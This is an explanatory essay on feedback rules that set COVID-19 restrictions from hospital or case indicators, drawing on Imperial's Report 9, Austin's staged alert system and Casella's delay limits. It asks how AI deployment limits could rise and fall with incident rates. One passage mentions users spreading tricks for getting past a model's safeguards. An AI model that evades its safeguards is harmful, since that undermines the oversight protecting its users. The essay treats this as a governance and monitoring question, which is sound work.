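# Setting limits on AI deployment by incident rates: the lockdown-level model and where it fails

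## How a feedback rule sets the level of restriction

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments tied the strictness of their public-health restrictions to numbers they monitored, such as reported cases or hospital admissions. When the number rose past a set value, shops and schools closed, and when it had fallen far enough, they reopened. Engineers call this feedback control. A household thermostat, for example, measures the room temperature, which the heating changes, and turns the heating on or off according to the latest reading.

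Limits on the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle rise and fall with the number of harmful incidents, as lockdown levels did with infections. A city can cap the number of driverless taxis on its streets, and a company can restrict who gets access to a model that runs on its own servers. Whether tying such limits to incidents would work depends on what can be measured, how late the measurement arrives, what the restriction can reach, who complies with it, and whether the harm grows by itself. Epidemics are the better place to start because researchers have worked out the rules for them in far more detail.

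### An on-off policy for Great Britain

A feedback rule sets the strength of a restriction based on the latest measurement of what the restriction is meant to influence. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated such a rule for Great Britain one week before the country's first lockdown, in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, an Imperial College London paper commonly known as Report 9. Their model placed a synthetic population in households, schools and workplaces, where the virus spread through contact between people.

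In the simulated policy, people with symptoms isolated at home throughout, and the rest of their household went into quarantine. Social distancing by everybody and the closure of schools and universities started whenever intensive care units diagnosed more than 100 new COVID-19 patients in a week, and stopped each time the weekly figure dropped below 50. In that run, these two heavier measures were in force about two-thirds of the time.

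The weekly intensive-care figure is the rule's *indicator*, the quantity it uses to set the level of restriction. Ferguson and colleagues chose it because testing was most complete among the most severely ill. A count of all infections would have been more direct, but nobody had one in March 2020. But the intensive-care figure lags behind infections, because patients reach intensive care long after they catch the virus.

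The *trigger threshold* is 100 and the *release threshold* is 50. The gap is meant to keep schools from closing and reopening from one week to the next when the indicator hovers around 100, as could happen with a single threshold. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion*, a later study of similar rules, adds a minimum number of days that any confinement must last. Report 9's policy has only two *restriction levels*, with the heavier measures or without them. A government can add levels in between, each with its own set of limits.

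The *lever* is the concrete means by which a restriction acts, in this case contact between people. In the model, distancing cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75% and contacts at work by 25%, while contacts within the household rose by 25%. These figures already include a guess about *adherence*, the degree to which people do what the restriction requires. The guess is explicit for some measures, with 70% of households complying with home isolation and 50% with quarantine. Keeling, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK*, instead inferred adherence from British hospital and death records. They estimated it at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a range from 0.36 to 0.70, which is wide for such an important quantity.

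The last part is the *total delay*, the time from a change in the real situation to the effect of the response. It includes detection, reporting, decision and implementation. Report 9 assumes that an infected person takes about five days to develop symptoms and, if the case is serious, another five to reach hospital. Ferguson and colleagues put the lag between introducing a measure and seeing its effect in hospital numbers at two to three weeks. The indicator can therefore keep rising for some time after schools close, and an impatient government might conclude that the closures had failed.

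### Growth, decline and the time spent under restriction

Infections grow exponentially because each new case causes further cases. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Report 9's central assumption was an R of 2.4 without restrictions, with an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the ones it causes. A hundred infections then lead to 240 new ones about a week later, and 576 a week after that. The *doubling time*, the time infections take to double, is about five days. Restrictions reduce contacts, which lowers R, and once R is below one the epidemic shrinks.

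Five days was probably too optimistic. According to *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, unchecked confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average, and the effect of distancing typically took at least nine days to show. At that rate, cases increase eightfold in nine days.

A little arithmetic explains why Report 9's restrictions were on for most of the time. Call the reproduction number R_open while the heavier measures are off and R_closed while they are on. Leave aside the immunity that people acquire along the way. If the indicator keeps cycling between the same two thresholds, each climb has to cancel each fall, and since growth and decline are both exponential, this gives

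share of time under restriction = ln R_open / (ln R_open − ln R_closed)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that R is 1.6 with the measures off and 0.8 with them on. The share is then 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.22), or about 68%. Epidemics with these values climb about twice as fast as they fall, so the falls take up two-thirds of the calendar.

The thresholds do not appear in the formula. This fits Ferguson and colleagues' finding that a lower release threshold made each spell of restriction longer and reduced deaths somewhat, but did not change the total share of time under restriction. That share is smaller when the virus is less contagious or the package of measures is more effective.

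The formula also shows that the scheme fails if the strictest available measures only bring R to exactly one. The logarithm of R_closed is then zero and the share is 100%, so infections stop growing but never come down, and the restrictions never lift. *A modelling study highlights the power of detecting and isolating asymptomatic* contains a simulation of nearly this case. Its rule imposed a lockdown when COVID-19 patients filled half of the intensive-care beds set aside for them, and lifted it at 30%. With an R of 4 in normal life and 1 under lockdown, hospitals collapsed in every area. Changing the thresholds cannot make up for measures that are too weak, although an earlier trigger would have stopped the growth at a lower level.

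The trigger threshold does matter a great deal for the harm done. These are Report 9's projections over two years for an R of 2.4, with all four measures in use and a release threshold at a quarter of the trigger:

| Trigger: new intensive-care cases per week | Deaths | Peak intensive-care beds needed | Share of time under restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
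| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

The model projected 510,000 deaths without any restrictions, and Britain could provide about 5,000 beds. Moving the trigger from 60 to 400 seems a very poor trade-off, because it more than quadruples the deaths and avoids roughly seven weeks of restrictions in two years. For other values of R, between 2.0 and 2.6, the same four measures were in force for 55% to 85% of the time.

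A small share of time under restrictions does not always mean a good outcome, though. In Ferguson and colleagues' simulation with schools open and R at 2.6, distancing was in force for only 56% of the time at the highest trigger, but 120,000 people died and demand for beds peaked at 17,000. Presumably the restrictions could be lifted because so many people had already caught the virus and become immune.

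Keeling and colleagues got a much worse result from a rule of the same type. In their model, each region of the UK locked down when it had more than 45 intensive-care patients per million inhabitants and reopened when occupancy declined. Because of the delay, restrictions switched on and off only a few times. The rule kept hospitals within capacity, but the model still projected 155,000 deaths by the start of 2023, compared with about 201,000 in 2020 alone with no control. The two models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a rule designed to protect hospital capacity allows any number of infections as long as there are enough beds.

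All of these figures come from simulations. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* lists Report 9 among the projections that repurposed influenza models and filled gaps in the data with assumptions. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the relations between them.

### Incidents, exposure and hazard rate

Applying any of this to AI requires a counterpart to the intensive-care figure. The obvious candidate is the AI incident, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as a driverless taxi knocking over a cyclist. This definition follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, whose *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential danger. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of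 reports, also includes near misses, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also notes that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. These questions have practical consequences for a feedback rule. Near misses should be more frequent than injuries and so give an earlier signal, but they are also easier to leave unreported.

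*Exposure* is the amount of use during which harm could occur. For the taxis, it is the number of miles driven. The *hazard rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. This term is unrelated to the OECD's "hazards". A fleet that drives 5 million miles in a month and has 10 collisions has a hazard rate of 2 collisions per million miles.

Suppose the city finds this too high and halves the fleet. The next month, the taxis drive 2.5 million miles and have 5 collisions. The number of collisions has halved, but the hazard rate is still 2 per million miles because the cars are as safe as before. If the city set the cap by the hazard rate, it would keep the cap until somebody improved the cars. If it used the number of collisions instead, it might lift the cap, have 10 collisions again, and put the cap back without having learned anything.

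The comparison with lockdowns seems to me to fail in an important respect. Social distancing slows the growth of an epidemic, so fewer people are infected when the restrictions end. A cap on taxis limits harm only while it is in force, and any lasting improvement has to come from repairs made in the meantime. But such harm does not double every few days, so a late response does much less damage. Some AI harms may be closer to an infection. If users pass on a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, each successful user can create several more, and their number can keep doubling.

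### Reacting to harm and acting before it

A feedback rule can tighten restrictions only after something has gone wrong. A precaution is a restriction imposed before any harm is seen, on the basis of a forecast, a test or simple caution. Most real decisions mix the two. When the British government issued its "stay at home" order on 23 March 2020, the UK had reported 335 deaths, as Keeling and colleagues record. Report 9, which informed policymaking, had projected hundreds of thousands of deaths. The reported deaths were evidence that the epidemic had arrived, but the case for such a drastic step rested mostly on the forecast.

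Feedback works best when small harms come early and often, so that the indicator rises while there is still time to respond. If the first incident could be a catastrophe, the indicator stays at zero until it is too late, and only precautions taken in advance can help.

### How far researchers have taken the comparison

Researchers have used methods from disease surveillance to interpret AI incident reports. The most direct example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), favours expert judgement over automatic triggers based on counts and leaves the design of trigger thresholds to future work. But a literature search in December 2026 found no published design that raises and lowers limits on the public deployment of general AI models according to incident rates.

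*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes the closest working system to the lockdown-level model, in which AI agents repair faults in a Microsoft cloud network under five levels of trust. At the lowest level, the agent only suggests actions and a human carries them out. If the agent's failure rate for one category of fault passes a threshold within a set period, the system automatically demotes it for that category. Promotion requires sustained good performance. The system has nearly every part of a feedback rule, but adherence is hardly an issue because Microsoft is restricting its own software.

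Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a comparable rule for robots in places such as hospitals and care homes. A robot whose monitored performance falls short automatically drops one level of autonomy. In their worked example, a robot earns its status by completing at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours. Eide and Holt say they have not validated these values, and 400 hours is a short test for so low a limit. It allows only one intervention, and a robot that needed help at twice the permitted rate would still pass about 40% of the time by luck, if interventions occur independently.

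In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) present a purely theoretical mathematical scheme that continually estimates the risk from a single AI system and adjusts that system's data, hardware and models in response.

One obstacle to going further is the lack of an agreed baseline. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* notes that for harms that are always present at some level, such as non-consensual deepfakes, both the acceptable baseline and the rate of change that should prompt escalation still need to be defined. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that, instead of fixed triggers, regulation may do better with open-ended standards that do not specify in advance which information must prompt action, since these leave regulators room to respond to what they did not foresee. But someone then has to debate and decide each case, which adds days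 or weeks to the total delay.

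## Austin, Texas: restriction levels set by hospital admissions

In May 2020, Austin, Texas, adopted a feedback rule much like the ones in Report 9. The city and surrounding Travis County announced a risk stage from 1 to 5, based mainly on the number of COVID-19 patients admitted to the area's hospitals each day. Each stage had its own list of precautions. University researchers calculated the thresholds with the officials who would use them and published their reasoning, which few designers of such systems did.

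### The two-stage pilot

Austin's mayor and the county judge, who in Texas heads the county government, asked for an analysis of when to lock down again. In response, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) proposed a rule with only two levels in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*. Their model covered the metropolitan area's 2.2 million people until September 2021. From 1 May 2020, when the state made Austin relax its first stay-at-home order, the simulated city was either open, with transmission 40% below its original rate, or locked down, with transmission 90% below it.

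A lockdown started when the seven-day average of new admissions rose above a trigger. It ended when the average fell back below the trigger and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the beds available for them. A computer searched for the trigger that gave the fewest expected days of lockdown while keeping the probability of running out of beds at 1% or less. This trigger was 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 a day after that, presumably higher because more people would be immune by then.

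Under this rule, the simulated city spent an average of 135 days in lockdown, compared with 555 under an unbroken lockdown. A trigger of 50 also kept hospitals within capacity but needed over 150 more days of lockdown. About 2,900 people died under the rule, compared with 81 under an unbroken lockdown. Nearly the same number died under the rule as with no further lockdown, although that comparison leaves out the deaths that overcrowded hospitals would have caused. Duque and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the rule to minimize illness and death.

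The result also depended heavily on how well older and chronically ill people could shield themselves. Duque and colleagues assumed that shielding would cut transmission to this group by 95%. When they assumed 80% instead, the best triggers fell to 30 and 110 admissions, the city spent almost a year in lockdown, and deaths more than doubled.

### Why admissions and not cases or deaths

A good indicator responds soon after the real situation changes and keeps a steady relation to what it stands for. Confirmed cases can give an early signal, but they also rise when more people get tested, and testing capacity changed quickly in 2020. Deaths are harder to miscount but come far too late. A fatal illness lasts three weeks on average, according to *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021), which expanded the pilot into a system with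 more levels. Reporting takes further time. The number of patients in hospital is also a flawed indicator, because it depends on how long patients stay as well as how many arrive.

New admissions avoid most of this. According to *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, a study of the Austin area, they lag infections by 11 or 12 days, and patients have no symptoms for about the first half of that time.

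Admissions were also frequent enough for a seven-day average to show real changes. At 50 a day, hospitals admit 350 patients a week, and if patients arrive independently, that total typically varies by about 19, or 5%, by chance. At 5 a day, the chance variation is 17%. A rise in the seven-day average from 45 to 55 therefore almost certainly reflects a real change, while a rise from 4.5 to 5.5 could easily be due to chance.

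In July 2020, the hospital admissions average jumped from 64.6 to 74.8 in a single update, past the value of 70 that could trigger the strictest stage. Austin Monitor's *Austin Public Health could push for more restrictions as Covid-19 hospitalizations surge* (2020) explains that hospitals had been leaving out patients who contracted COVID-19 while already in hospital, and that the health authority had corrected the data. A change in what counts as an event can therefore push an indicator over a threshold even when the epidemic has not changed.

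Admissions later proved a poor guide to when the city should return to the lightest stage. *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021) simulated the Delta variant under the thresholds then in use. In 21% of the simulated epidemics, the city relaxed to Stage 1 before the end of the year, and each relaxation led to a rapid surge that could threaten intensive care. The surges disappeared when relaxing to Stage 1 also required fewer than five new cases per 100,000 people in the previous week. Case counts were therefore useful as an extra condition for relaxing restrictions, although the system's designers had rejected them as the main trigger.

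### Four levels and a limit of 331 beds

Yang and colleagues' model has four stages. The R values in the table apply to a population with no immunity, and the last column gives the thresholds the computer selected.

| Stage | Example measures | Estimated R | Admissions per day, seven-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Masks and distancing recommended | 2.29 | Below 10 |
| Yellow | Mask mandate, some limits on indoor dining and bars | 1.87 | 10 to 20 |
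| Orange | Mask mandate, no indoor dining, no medium or large gatherings | 1.45 | 20 to 120 |
| Red | Stay-at-home order, no public activities or gatherings | 1.02 | Above 120 |

R is 1.02 in the red stage, so infections cannot fall unless enough residents are immune. If 10% are immune, R is about 0.92 in the red stage and admissions slowly fall, but R is still 1.3 in the orange stage.

The goal was to keep the number of COVID-19 patients needing intensive care within the 331 intensive-care beds that Austin's hospitals could set aside for them. The hospitals had 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients in total, but about 30% of those hospitalized needed intensive care, so the intensive-care beds would run out at around 1,100 patients.

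To choose between thresholds, Yang and colleagues gave every day a penalty. A day in blue counted as 1 unit, and each step up multiplied the penalty by ten, so a day in red counted as 1,000. They used a computer to search for the thresholds with the lowest expected total penalty among those that kept intensive care within its limit in at least 95% of 300 simulated epidemics. They then tested the chosen thresholds on 300 new simulations, because thresholds tuned to one set of random epidemics may do worse on another.

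The rule has no gap between trigger and release thresholds. Instead, each stage must last at least 14 days, which also gives the measures time to show up in the indicator after a lag of 11 or 12 days. This minimum can prolong a red stage that is no longer necessary. In this model it also applies to tightening, so a city that has just entered orange has to wait two weeks before it can move to red. A designer could exempt tightening from the minimum, but stages would then change more often.

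### Five rules compared

Yang and colleagues ran the optimized rule against four others, each over 300 simulated epidemics from October 2020 to September 2021.

| Rule | Strictest stage begins at | Median days in strictest stage | Probability of exceeding 331 beds | Median peak of intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% | 255 |
| Optimized, two stages | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% | 268 |
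| Optimized for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% | 275 |
| France's intensive-care rule | 60% of intensive-care beds occupied | 39 | 38% | 312 |
| Harvard's case-incidence rule | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% | 122 |

The French rule led to almost three times as many days in red as the optimized one and a far higher risk of running out of beds. *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, a study of Chicago, found that intensive-care occupancy keeps rising for around two weeks after restrictions begin. In Austin, 60% meant 199 patients, and two more weeks of growth could easily fill the remaining beds. Patients also stay in intensive care for some time, which probably kept the red stage in force after infections had fallen.

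The comparison is somewhat unfair to France, however, because the researchers fitted their own thresholds to Austin but used the French ones unadjusted and left out France's additional condition on case numbers. The Chicago study concluded that occupancy can work as a trigger if the threshold is low enough and officials act promptly. Part of the 38% may therefore come from a threshold that was too high for Austin.

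Harvard's rule, which the Harvard Global Health Institute had proposed as a guide to reopening, always kept patient numbers within capacity, but it held the city in red for six weeks and left most of the intensive-care beds empty. That is wasteful by Yang and colleagues' objective, though someone who also cares about infections that do not end in intensive care might prefer it. The simulation also favored case counts as an indicator, because it assumed that testing always finds one infection in ten. It therefore left out the changes in testing that had led the designers to reject case counts.

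Intermediate levels did the most to reduce time in lockdown. The two-stage rule, which had only yellow and red, led to 65 days of red, compared with 14 under the four-stage rule, with about the same risk to hospitals. Orange slows an epidemic enough that red is rarely needed, and when the four-stage rule did trigger red, it could often be lifted after the minimum of two weeks.

How much this is worth depends on the cost of orange. In the worst case, the four-stage city would spend every day outside red in orange. If each step up multiplied the cost by ten, its year would cost 48,500 units, against about 67,900 under the two-stage rule. If each step only tripled the cost, the two-stage rule would cost less, at about 2,600 units against 3,500. Restaurant owners might well dispute the factor of ten, because they would have had to close their dining rooms for most of the year.

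The third rule used the right indicator but set the wrong limit. It kept hospitals within their 1,500 beds, but intensive care overflowed in one simulation out of five.

### What the city did with its thresholds

All of these results assume that people comply with each stage and that the stages change automatically. In practice, Austin's officials decided each time whether to change the stage.

The first test came almost at once, at the end of June 2020, when the average stood at 55 and was climbing towards 70, the trigger for Stage 5 (red). Pagano (2020), in *City revises Covid-19 guidelines chart*, reported that the city then replaced the 70 with a threshold between 70 and 123, depending on how fast admissions were rising. The average reached 75 a week later and the city stayed in Stage 4. This followed the revised rule, but setting a threshold in advance has little point if officials can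 move it when the indicator comes near. Admissions did fall again without a Stage 5, after new mask requirements and other distancing measures. The mayor had said that another lockdown was not feasible unless the governor allowed it.

Officials were equally slow to relax restrictions. In August the average was low enough for Stage 3, but the county stayed in Stage 4 because intensive care was still full, the health authority, Mark Escott, explained in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin-Travis County to remain in stage four coronavirus risk guidelines*. The television station KVUE reported that Escott also wanted to see two weeks in the Stage 3 range first. These conditions resemble the pilot's bed requirement and the later model's minimum stay.

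In October 2020, the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated and found that the city should enter the two strictest stages earlier. City leaders feared that announcing this immediately would undermine public trust, so they waited until hospitalizations began to rise. Just before Thanksgiving, they lowered the Stage 5 trigger to 50 (Sullivan, 2020, *Amidst COVID-19 Surge, Austin-Travis County Moves to Stage 5 Restrictions*). This time they followed the trigger closely, declaring Stage 5 on 23 December after the average passed 50 on 21 December.

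The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at just below 200 on 12 January 2021. Stage 5 lasted 48 days, until 9 February, while the simulated median was 14 days. The simulation assumed 331 beds and a real stay-at-home order, neither of which Austin had.

Yang and colleagues credit the move to Stage 5 with preventing an overwhelming surge, "but just barely". They also point out that by March 2021 Travis County had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county that includes Houston. The mayor and Escott co-wrote the paper, and the comparison does not adjust for age, income or how many people could work from home. The alert system may have helped, but these figures cannot show how much.

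The city responded more slowly in the summer of 2021. *At Threshold of Stage Five COVID Precautions* (Sullivan, 2021) reported on the evening of 30 July that the admissions average had reached 50, but officials declared Stage 5 only after it had risen to 67 on 4 August. The City of Austin reported an average of 9 a month earlier, which implies a doubling time of about eleven days. At that rate, admissions grow by more than a third during a five-day delay.

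Duque and colleagues had recommended some discretion from the start, writing that triggers "should guide rather than dictate policy". An outbreak in a single nursing home, for example, could push admissions over the threshold without any wider spread, which is a good reason to let officials overrule a trigger. But the 95% assurance applies only to a rule that takes effect automatically, and nobody calculated what the assurance would be if officials could wait.

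### What the state allowed

The bigger difference between the model and the real system was that Austin could not order most of the restrictions its stages called for. *Governor Abbott Issues Executive Order To Open Bars In Qualifying Counties* (2020), a state order from October, allowed most businesses to operate at up to 75% capacity and overrode any stricter local rule. So when Stage 5 began in December, the city only recommended that restaurants close their dining rooms.

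On 29 December, the mayor and the county judge tried to go further by limiting restaurants to takeaway at night over the New Year holiday. Several bars stayed open despite the limits. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that two lower courts sided with the two officials before the Texas Supreme Court blocked the limits on 1 January.

Texas also had a feedback rule. If COVID-19 patients took up more than 15% of a region's total hospital capacity for seven days in a row, most businesses had to reduce occupancy from 75% to 50% until the share had been at or below 15% for seven days. According to Goodrich (2021), writing for the law firm Jackson Walker, these limits took effect in the Austin area on 10 January, 18 days after the city declared Stage 5. The state's indicator was therefore slower than the city's, but only the state's had legal force. The number of patients in intensive care peaked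 on 12 January. The limits cannot explain that peak, because the people they saved from infection would not have reached hospital until around 21 January.

The state soon reduced even this power. From March 2021, all businesses could open fully, and county judges could impose limits only above the 15% mark and never below half of capacity, according to *Governor Abbott Lifts Mask Mandate, Opens Texas 100 Percent*, a summary from the Governor's Strike Force to Open Texas. On 29 July 2021, Governor Greg Abbott issued *Relating to the continued response to the COVID-19 disaster* (2021), which abolished all operating limits, banned local mask mandates with few exceptions, and threatened fines of up to $1,000 for local governments and officials who defied it. Austin's average reached the Stage 5 threshold the next day.

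The same order required hospitals to report their bed capacity every day, so Austin could measure the surge as well as before but could only ask people to act on it. In August, TribLive reported 184 COVID-19 patients for the area's 200 intensive-care beds, and the mayor said the ban on local mandates was to blame. The order remained in force until June 2023, when the Texas Supreme Court confirmed in *Abbott v. Harris County* that a governor's disaster orders override local ones.

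### What the design depended on

Yang and colleagues could calculate thresholds because running out of intensive-care beds is a distinct disaster that can be defined by a number, and almost everyone, including people who disagreed about masks, agreed that it should not happen. But the number was less reliable than it looked. In simulations of the optimized rule, the median peak was 255 patients, so at least half of those epidemics would have overwhelmed the 200 beds that Austin actually had that winter. AI incidents have no obvious counterpart to this limit. The closest might be the number of incidents that a company's staff can investigate in a week. Without such a limit, somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable before anyone can optimize a threshold.

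The rule also needed frequent events. If a fleet of driverless taxis injures an average of four people a month, the monthly count will typically vary by about two through chance alone, so a threshold of six would often trigger restrictions even when the fleet had not become more dangerous.

Finally, the researchers had to estimate how much each stage reduces transmission. They fitted their model to hospital data from a period in which Austin had gone through a stay-at-home order, a reopening and a mask mandate, but the estimates were still rough. The assumed reductions for the four stages are 51.3%, 60.3%, 69.2% and 78.2%. These are almost evenly spaced, which suggests that the researchers interpolated the middle two. The pilot had assumed a 90% reduction under lockdown, much more than the later model assumed for its strictest stage. A stage's effect can also weaken over time if people tire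 of complying, so the team checked its assumptions every week.

The developer of a hosted AI model would start without such a history, because it may never have used most of its restriction levels. But it could try a restriction on a random sample of users and compare their incident rate with everyone else's, which no city could do with a lockdown.

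## The outbreaks of spring 2020: how delay limits feedback control

Austin's researchers found their thresholds by simulating hundreds of epidemics, and another city or virus would need new simulations. A general condition that relates the age of the data to the speed of the epidemic would be more useful. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, worked out such a condition from the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. It implies that delay was a serious problem for governments that hoped to let the virus spread at a controlled pace, but a much smaller one for governments that were willing to lock down early and hard.

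### The model and the four outbreaks

In Casella's model, people who catch the virus go through a latent period of four to six days, then infect others for about three days, and then remain ill for around a month without infecting anybody. The model leaves out immunity because even the worst outbreaks in Western Europe had infected less than 10% of the population at the time.

Infections therefore grow or shrink exponentially. Casella's equations link the reproduction number R to the growth rate r:

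R = (1 + r × latent period) × (1 + r × infectious period)

For Italy, the latent period was 4.3 days and the infectious period 3.1 days. With these values, an R of 4 gives a growth rate r of 0.27 per day, so infections double every 2.6 days.

The authorities had to track these infections through test reports, which came late because most people took a test only once they had serious symptoms, and laboratories then needed several more days. Casella estimated this delay from the time between each lockdown and the peak in newly reported cases.

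| | Initial doubling time (days) | Doubling time just before lockdown (days) | Delay of test reports (days) | Delay divided by second doubling time | R under lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5 | 4.3 | 12 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Italy | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9 | 1.7 | 0.82 |
| France | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.3 | 0.74 |
| UK | 3.4 | 5.8 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.97 |

In Italy and the UK, growth slowed before lockdown because of partial restrictions or official advice. It also slowed in China and France, where no restrictions were in force yet, perhaps because people were already keeping their distance out of fear. The delays in the table cover only testing and reporting. Casella adds two to four days for deciding on measures and putting them into effect, so the total delay was 11 to 16 days.

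Casella fitted all these values by hand and did no detailed error analysis, so they are approximate. But the four countries miss the condition by such a wide margin that moderate errors would not change the result.

### Why late corrections fail

Balancing a stick on the palm is a similar problem. Åström (2020) calculates in the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* that a person whose reactions lag by 0.07 seconds can reliably balance a stick only if it is longer than about half a metre. A shorter stick falls faster and tips too far before the hand moves. Engineers call such a process unstable because any small deviation grows by itself. Stein (2003) points out that most dangerous uses of automatic control involve unstable processes, often ones that diverge too fast for a human to control.

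An epidemic with R above one is unstable in the same sense. Suppose a government plans to let infections grow slowly, at a rate r, so that the population becomes immune without overwhelming the hospitals. Whenever infections depart from the plan, it tightens or relaxes restrictions in proportion to the deviation. But it only knows the deviation as it was τ days ago, where τ is the total delay. If x is the deviation and k the strength of the response, the simplest description is

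dx/dt = r · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

This can go wrong in two ways. If k is smaller than r, the correction is weaker than the growth, and the deviation keeps increasing. If k is too large, the government goes on tightening for days after infections have returned to the plan, drives them far below it, then relaxes for too long, and each swing is larger than the last. A workable k has to lie somewhere in between, and the range depends on the product of r and τ:

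- At rτ = 0.156, k can be anywhere from one to about nine times r.
- At rτ = 0.5, it can be at most about 2.5 times r.
- At rτ = 0.9, it can exceed r by only 17%.
- At rτ = 1, no value of k works.

The narrow range was a bigger problem in spring 2020 because governments did not know exactly what their measures did. Casella cites a study of eleven European countries in which lockdowns reduced R by 50% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 80%. For school closures, the average was 20% and the interval ran from 0 to 45%. A government that chooses its k from such estimates can easily miss even a fairly wide target.

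With the pre-lockdown doubling times in the table, rτ was about 1.2 in Italy and the UK, 1.6 in France and 1.9 in China, even without counting the days needed for decisions. So no government could have used this rule to keep infections on a path that steep, even if it had known the effect of every measure.

### Casella's condition

A more sophisticated rule could also use earlier measurements and how fast the deviation is changing. To find out how much this helps, Casella required the maximum sensitivity (Ms), a standard measure of robustness, to be below 2. Ms is the largest factor by which feedback can amplify a disturbance. With Ms below 2, the system remains stable even if the restrictions turn out to be up to twice as strong as assumed, or up to a third weaker.

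According to Åström, an unstable process with a delay always has an Ms of at least e^(rτ). For Ms to be below 2, rτ must be below ln 2, or about 0.69. Since the doubling time is ln 2 / r, the delay must be shorter than one doubling time. Åström's rule of thumb for practical designs is stricter than this theoretical limit. It requires rτ to be below 0.33, which means a delay of less than half a doubling time.

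Casella's limit is stricter still. Because the effect of restrictions was so uncertain, Casella also required the controller's response to vary evenly between slower and faster disturbances. An earlier analysis by Åström then gives

r × τ < 0.156

and dividing by ln 2 gives

total delay < 0.225 × doubling time

In the four outbreaks, the reporting delay alone was between 1.7 and 2.8 doubling times, which is 8 to 12 times the limit. It also exceeded Åström's looser limits, so the result does not depend on choosing a cautious limit. The same reasoning applies to anything that multiplies at a steady rate, including AI misuse that spreads from user to user.

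The condition also shows how much growth a government could safely allow. With a total delay of 12 days, infections could double at most once every 53 days, which corresponds to an R of about 1.1. Halving the delay would raise the limit only to about 1.2. Casella concludes that steering an epidemic at a higher R is "likely to be difficult or impossible". Casella reports that the British government tried this kind of strategy until 16 March 2020, and the Swedish government until at least June.

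When R is below one, deviations shrink by themselves, so a late correction is much less dangerous. Delay then mainly limits how quickly feedback can deal with something unexpected, such as a change in behaviour. With a delay of 12 days, dealing with it takes roughly eight days at best.

The biggest caveat is that the condition applies only to linear controllers, whose correction doubles when the deviation doubles. A lockdown that is either on or off is not linear. Casella treats the limit as a benchmark and says that no theorem extends it to every kind of feedback.

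This caution is justified. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (2007), Middleton and Miller proved that when a process grows exponentially, no linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate uncertain delays beyond some maximum. The formula in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) gives a maximum of 2/r, or about 2.9 doubling times, for a process like Casella's. But Middleton and Miller also cite proofs that a linear controller whose settings vary over time can tolerate delays of any length. These proofs assume that the designer knows the equations of the process, so they would have been little help to a government that did not know whether a lockdown would cut R by 10% or by 80%.

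### Locking down early and hard

Suppression avoids the problem because the government hardly has to adjust its measures. In Casella's version, the government waits until reported active cases reach a threshold, then imposes drastic measures and keeps them in place. It does not need to know exactly how strong the measures are, as long as they bring R below one.

The number of infections then starts to fall almost at once, but newly reported cases keep rising for the length of the reporting delay. Active cases, meaning people who have tested positive and not yet recovered, peak even later. In Casella's model, they peaked at about 8 times their level at lockdown in Italy and 10 times in France.

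Growth during the reporting delay accounts for much of this overshoot. Italian cases doubled every 5.2 days, so they grew 3.3-fold in nine days. The remaining factor of about 2.4 arises because people already infected kept appearing in the reports, while those who had fallen ill earlier took about a month to recover.

A government has to allow for this when it chooses its threshold. In Italy, about 4% of active cases needed intensive care. At the same rate, a country with 5,000 intensive-care beds could cope with a peak of 125,000 active cases. If the overshoot is a factor of 8, it has to lock down at about 15,600 active cases, when about 600 of its beds are occupied. Waiting one more doubling time would double the peak. It must be hard to persuade the public to accept a lockdown while seven-eighths of the beds are still free, and Casella warns that politicians without mathematical training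 may understand the overshoot only when it is too late.

The measures also have to be strong enough, because a small difference in the strength of a lockdown can make a very large difference to how long it has to last. China's lockdown brought R down to 0.64, at which infections halve in about 13 days. At Italy's 0.82, halving takes about 27 days. At the UK's estimated 0.97, it would take nearly seven months, so reported cases there levelled off instead of falling. An R of 0.9 would have halved infections in about two months.

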